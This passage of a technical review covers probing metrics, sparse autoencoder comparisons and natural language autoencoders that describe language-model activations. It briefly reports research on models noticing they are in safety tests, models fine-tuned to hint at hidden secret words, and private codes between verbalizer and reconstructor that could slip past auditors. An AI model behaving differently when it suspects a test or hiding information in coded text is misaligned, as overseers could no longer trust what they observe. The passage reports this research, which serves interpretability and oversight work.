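At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. The variational code cut the probe's hidden layers to 33 and 49 neurons for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random labels for eight of ten probe architectures, while description length was shorter for the real labels for all ten. Code length also clearly separated layers 1 and 2, whose order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

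Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, but their results include an exception. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), they compared layer 2 of ELMo with the same layer of a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. The online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random layer (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

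Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks trade fit against complexity in this way. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. In one set-up, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape, and in another, watermarks were more reliable than shape but harder to learn. For each clue, they estimated a fixed number of bits from a learning curve and a number of bits per example from the remaining errors, then calculated the amount of data at which the shortest description switches from one clue to another. The networks switched from colour to shape, or from shape to watermarks, at close to the predicted amounts, with a correlation of 0.976. So the feature set with the shortest description at a given sample size may also be the one a network would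 learn from that much data, but this doesn't identify which features an already trained network represents.

### Keeping fit and complexity separate

Description length counts a bit of probe complexity the same as a bit of error. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that this trade-off depends on a prior over probes, and that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour some probes. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity instead. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the curve through these probes is the Pareto frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number, but Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting that number without the curve.

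They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of its size). For neural networks, they shuffled the labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. For each language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings.

They argue that judging by simplicity alone makes no more sense than judging by accuracy alone. If only simplicity counts, a plain index of words comes out best, because a very simple probe can use little beyond a word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and the plain index predicted word classes better than BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. A dictionary that gave words the labels they had in the training data got 72% to 87% of word classes right, depending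 on the language.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such tasks are too easy, and moved to predicting whole parse trees. On that task, BERT had an English hypervolume of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random vectors and 0.32 for the word index. In Marathi, fastText was still slightly ahead of BERT, at 0.27 to 0.25. Researchers can apply the method to encoding probes by plotting variance explained against bits per input or number of weights, with one curve for each feature set. If the curves cross, they have to say how much complexity matters, whereas with a single total in bits that choice is implicit.

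In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues weigh the three measures they propose for a probe's complexity:

- **Number of weights**, as in the AIC and BIC. It is simple to calculate, but treats a probe that relies on a few features like one that spreads its weight over 500. It also gives a linear and a non-linear probe the same complexity if they have the same number of weights, although the non-linear one can often learn more functions.
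- **Description length.** It can recognise a sparse probe as simple, and takes correlations between weights into account. But it requires a class of probes and a code for them, and there may be no natural one.
- **Sample complexity**, the number of examples a probe needs to reach a given score, which researchers can read off a learning curve. It allows comparisons between different kinds of probe and shows whether a feature set failed only because data were scarce. It doesn't necessarily capture how many functions the probe could learn.

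All three measure the probe, so none of them penalizes a feature set for the information it contains. In their earlier paper on probing, Ivanova and colleagues recommended description length for estimating how easily later parts of a network could extract a feature, not for comparing feature sets.

### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Researchers now apply these ideas most actively in choosing between sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions. These features come from the network, unlike word classes, but comparing them raises the same problem. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved steadily with the size of the dictionary and the number of active entries, so R² alone is not enough to rank dictionaries.

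Researchers often compare dictionaries at equal sparsity, meaning the same average number of active entries per token. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries on Pythia-160M at three sizes and three levels of sparsity. At one size, with about 32 active entries per token, five methods had R² values from 0.84 to 0.96. The method that scored 0.96 produced 874 duplicate entries, and only 72% of its dictionary was usable, while one that scored 0.90 had 15 duplicates and a fully usable dictionary. Comparing at equal sparsity also favours larger dictionaries, because it ignores the extra bits needed to specify which of their entries are active.

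Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, include this cost. If *L*₀ entries out of *D* are active and each needs *B* bits for its strength, an activation takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. They applied this to a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 and to two extreme alternatives, with *B* = 7.

| Description of a GPT-2 activation | Dictionary size | Active entries | Bits per token |
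|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 units themselves | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text of 128 tokens | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | 2,006 |

The sender transmits all the units, so they need no index. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but its formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,006. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description.

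Under the same formula, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries adds one bit for each active entry, so the larger dictionary is preferable only if it reaches the same R² with at most 62 active entries instead of 65.

Most of the autoencoder's advantage over the raw units disappears when the two are compared at equal fidelity. The autoencoder explains 93% of the variance, while the raw units are exact apart from rounding, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. For Gaussian units, the shortest code that leaves 7% of the variance unexplained takes ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits per unit. That is about 1,470 bits for the layer, and fewer if the code exploits correlations between units.

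The table also omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes 134 million bits, which is 134 bits per token over a million tokens and about one bit per token over 100 million. For a fixed dictionary, as for a probe's weights, the bits per token shrink as the corpus grows. But a dictionary could instead store every activation in a corpus of a million tokens. Naming an entry would then take only 20 bits, far fewer than 1,405, so memorisation would look better if the dictionary weren't counted. When it is counted, each token adds an entry of 5,376 bits, and the total is more than sending the raw units would take. Fel and colleagues include the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats it as shared in advance and leaves it out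 of the count.

#### Splitting and grouping features

Description length can reverse a choice based on sparsity. Suppose two yes/no features are each active on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can store both, or it can store three entries that are never active together, for the first feature alone, the second alone, and both at once. The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average if the features ever occur together. If the features are independent, it has 0.19 active entries per token instead of 0.20, but needs 0.954 bits instead of 0.938. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-entry version needs only 0.685 bits, while the two-entry version still needs 0.938.

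Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and rounded the strengths of the active entries to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error. A middle-sized dictionary gave the shortest descriptions, and its entries looked like pen strokes. Larger dictionaries contained nearly whole digits, and smaller ones contained small fragments.

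Fel and colleagues used description length to test whether a feature should be a single direction or a group of directions. Specifying which 32 of 24,576 single entries are active takes about 349 bits. If the same entries come in groups of four, specifying which 8 of the 6,144 groups are active takes about 85 bits. On DINOv3, when they allowed 20% of the variance to be lost, groups gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tested. Groups of two to four directions were best.

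#### Short descriptions and mixed features

The feature set with the shortest description doesn't always have the clearest features. Mencattini and colleagues show that when two concepts often occur together, an autoencoder with a limited number of active entries can reduce its error by merging them into one feature. Keeping them separate then requires more active entries or a larger error. They also used their theory and autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2 to test existing measures of how mixed a dictionary's features are, and none of the widely used measures clearly passed.

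Small dictionaries are particularly prone to such mixing. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 entries on Gemma-2-2b and found far more mixing of correlated features at 4,096 entries and below, and some even at the largest size. The number of active entries also matters. In a simulation with 50 known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that a 25-entry dictionary had the cleanest features when about 7.6 entries were active on average, which is how many of the simulation's 25 most frequent features would be active on average. With fewer or more active entries, the features were more mixed. Comparing two dictionaries at equal sparsity can therefore put one at its best setting and the other far from it.

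## Written explanations as feature sets

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English, whereas sparse autoencoders leave researchers to work out what each dictionary entry means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic uses it to look for hidden problems in its models before release.

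A written description isn't strictly a feature set, because a model writes it after reading the activation, whereas word classes exist independently of the network. But researchers score both by variance explained and can misread a high score in the same way.

### How the method works

The method uses two copies of the language model under study, the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its own activation at the end of that prompt into a prediction of the original one. Training has five steps:

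1. Collect activations from ordinary text at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target model, and scale each to length 1.
2. Ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise the text before each activation, concentrating on what matters for predicting the next word.
3. Fine-tune the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This is the warm start.
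4. Let the verbalizer describe new activations, and let the reconstructor predict each activation from its description.
5. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, with a penalty for drifting from its style after the warm start. Update the reconstructor by ordinary regression on the same descriptions, and return to step 4.

If *x* is the activation, *z* the description and *r* the reconstructor, the loss is

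$$\mathcal{L} = E\lVert x - r(z)\rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as R², which was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The loss does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers eventually produced garbled text while R² kept rising. The warm start and the penalty on style keep the descriptions in English.

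### A probe that contains the network

The reconstructor predicts activations from text, so it is an encoding probe. But it is far more flexible than a linear probe, since it is initialized with the same layers that produced the activation. If a description repeated the whole input, the reconstructor could nearly recompute the activation, because it would process the same words with similar weights and would only have to pass the result to the end of its prompt.

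This is the letters example from Ivanova and colleagues, with a probe flexible enough to use the letters. The earlier proof about deterministic mappings shows that, with such a probe, no summary of the text can score higher than the text itself. If length were not limited, the best description by this score would therefore be a copy of the text.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe verbatim repetition of the context as a degenerate solution of the training objective. They trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B, using texts of up to 300 tokens and descriptions of up to 150, so a description could hold at least half of any text. When the verbalizer read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 in the standard version.

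They then trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text, without any description. It reached an R² of 0.64 on held-out documents, about four fifths of the autoencoder's roughly 0.8, even though the autoencoder's descriptions could be 12 times as long as that text. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because this version did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests.

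Longer training lowered scores on two of those tests. In one, Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and a judge model checked whether the description of its activation named a method it could plausibly have used. In the other, the judge used descriptions to guess which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a book excerpt came from. Both scores rose steeply in the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. Ranking the descriptions by variance explained would favour those from later in training, which did worse on both tests.

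### What the text alone can do

If a description mostly passes on the input, a model that reads the input should do just as well. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this test on two older methods in which a language model answers questions about activations. LIT fine-tunes a model to read the activations of every token in a text. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a copy of the target model without further training. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the baseline, the same language model received the question and the input text, but no activations.

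On Llama 3, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral, a model of about the same size, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Reading the activations gave no overall advantage on either model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain these scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from the activations it produces at layer 15 of Llama 3. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the recovered text alone.

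| Question | LIT, from activations | Llama 3, from the text | Llama 3, from recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

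The recovered texts were almost as useful as the originals, so LIT could have got its answers by recovering the text from the activations. This explanation is weaker for methods that use a single activation, such as the standard natural language autoencoder. When Li and colleagues recovered the text from one token's activation, the answers were right only about 30% of the time.

A language model used as a probe also has knowledge from its own training. Li and colleagues tested two methods that use such a probe, LIT and Patchscopes, on biographies of invented people. When only the target model had been trained on the biographies, both methods scored zero. When only the model reading the activations had been trained on them, LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes tested, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct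 answers were probably guesses.

These experiments didn't include natural language autoencoders, but the objection applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all the tests they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's answer. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a baseline that read only the transcript. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues likewise say that models that answer questions about activations are hard to evaluate because text inversion is possible.

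### Evidence for more than the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions by editing them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed every rabbit-related word in the description to a mouse equivalent and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model by adding the difference between the two predictions to its activation. About half the time, the model ended its line in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

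The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this objection. When a system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward and the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

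Descriptions of a model's activations during a safety test often mention that the situation looks like a test, even when the model's answer doesn't. The team also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, and such mentions became less frequent or stayed level. The descriptions could still reflect only the text, since the text changed too. In a stronger check, the team steered the model towards or away from representing a test situation, and the frequency of such mentions changed in the expected direction in all six tests they tried.

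Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, the period of a book excerpt or the native language of an essay writer, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations, taken at four to eight points in the text, than from the text itself. So the model had information that it couldn't report when it read the text.

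Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did even better from the text alone. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the network's processing made the information usable by a weaker predictor. Some of the verbalizer's skill may also come from its warm start, which trained it on summaries by another Claude model. Giving Qwen3-8B summaries of the same length by that model would show how much the activations add.

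The cleanest test keeps the text constant and changes the network. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models, with each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They used the original models' verbalizers without further training. All copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

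The text and the verbalizer's knowledge were the same for all three copies of a model, so neither can explain this difference. The result shows that descriptions can carry information specific to a network, but not that their other claims are true.

### Sufficiency and faithfulness

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to recover the activation. A description is faithful if it correctly describes the role the activation plays in producing the output.

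A description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to predict the state's vector from the part about the words alone. If someone replaced the rest with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the predicted vector. Changing the state and watching the model's output could show that the claim is false, but comparing vectors can't. The arbitrary numbers that perfectly predicted the activations of four words in an earlier example are an extreme case of this problem.

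Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score is related to truth. Deleting a single true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims close to the topic also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score tracks closeness to the topic. The deleted claims were also all about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it. Šekrst and Geld accept that steering bears on faithfulness, but point out that it is a separate test from reconstruction. They think the experiment with rewards still leaves open whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards particular answers.

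Other experiments support their argument as it applies to claims about the text, which are the easiest to check. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder's reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The right description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against versions of itself with one false claim. Guessing would win 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 points.

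*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction score, but masking the content words lowered it sharply, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the gist.

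*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), from the research-training programme MATS, tests the effect of using false descriptions in the warm start. The researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each text, trained one autoencoder on these and another on ordinary summaries, and had a judge model check the final descriptions against the text.

| Texts for the warm start | R² from Claude's texts, after the warm start | R² from the verbalizer's descriptions, after full training | True claims after full training |
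|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders had nearly the same R², though the claims in one's explanations were true about ten times as often. Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the score. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an R² of 0.67.

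These autoencoders were small, and larger ones produce more true claims. The MATS researchers note that in Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true, although its R² was lower, at 0.61.

When Bazzani and Mossing had a judge directly reward true claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. Vague descriptions earn this reward easily because, as Denamganaï explains, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Limiting the reward to 50 extra steps at the end of training made claims considerably more accurate and barely worsened results on the other tests, apart from lowering sensitivity to concepts added by steering.

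A high score could also come from a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on synthetic texts, and detected them by switching to a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. In Anthropic's models, shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered R² only slightly, so private codes seem to contribute little to the score there.

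### Putting descriptions on an equal footing

The methods for matching feature sets carry over to written descriptions, and researchers have tried some of them, though not always for this purpose.

Every autoencoder described here limits the length of its descriptions. Anthropic's descriptions stay under 500 tokens and its training texts are longer, so a description can't copy the whole input. A limit also discourages filler. In another MATS experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement-learning steps, presumably because the sentence took up some of the 150 allowed tokens without improving the reconstruction.

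But a length limit doesn't remove false claims that help the reconstructor, or short quotations from the end of the text. It is a crude form of a penalty on bits, with no penalty for descriptions up to the limit. A researcher could compare descriptions with equally long excerpts from the end of the text, at several lengths. The reconstructor that read only 12 tokens provides one point for this comparison, and a version that read 150 tokens would almost certainly score higher than 0.64.

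**Summaries of the input.** The MATS experiment with ordinary summaries comes close to this baseline. Claude summarized the text without seeing any activations, and the reconstructor reached an R² of 0.61 from these summaries, compared with 0.70 from the verbalizer's finished descriptions. The prompt asked for two or three points of 10 to 20 words each, well within the 150-token limit. A short summary of the text was therefore enough to recover most of the variance that the descriptions explained.

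The gap of 0.09 probably overstates what access to the activation adds, because the reconstructor had trained for much longer by the time it reached 0.70. A fairer test would train two reconstructors for the same amount of time, one on summaries and one on descriptions of equal length, then compare them on held-out texts.

An R² averaged over all token positions gives most of its weight to positions irrelevant to the researcher's question. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions and found that on three of their four datasets, only 1% to 30% of positions produced a description about the threat they were looking for. A simple model that chose positions based on the structure of the conversation kept 95.8% of the success rate on three datasets while using only 5% of positions. They selected positions to save computation, but the same method could restrict a comparison to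 positions with relevant descriptions.

One can also score the informative words within a description. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the text's last token. The reward combined the overlap in proper nouns and numbers between the original and recovered texts with another model's accuracy in answering questions from the recovered text. With Llama 3 activations, this raised the share of questions answered correctly from 0.46 to 0.61. Invented names and dates lower such a score but have little effect on R². However, a word-for-word copy of the input would get a perfect score, so this method needs a text-only baseline as much as R² does.
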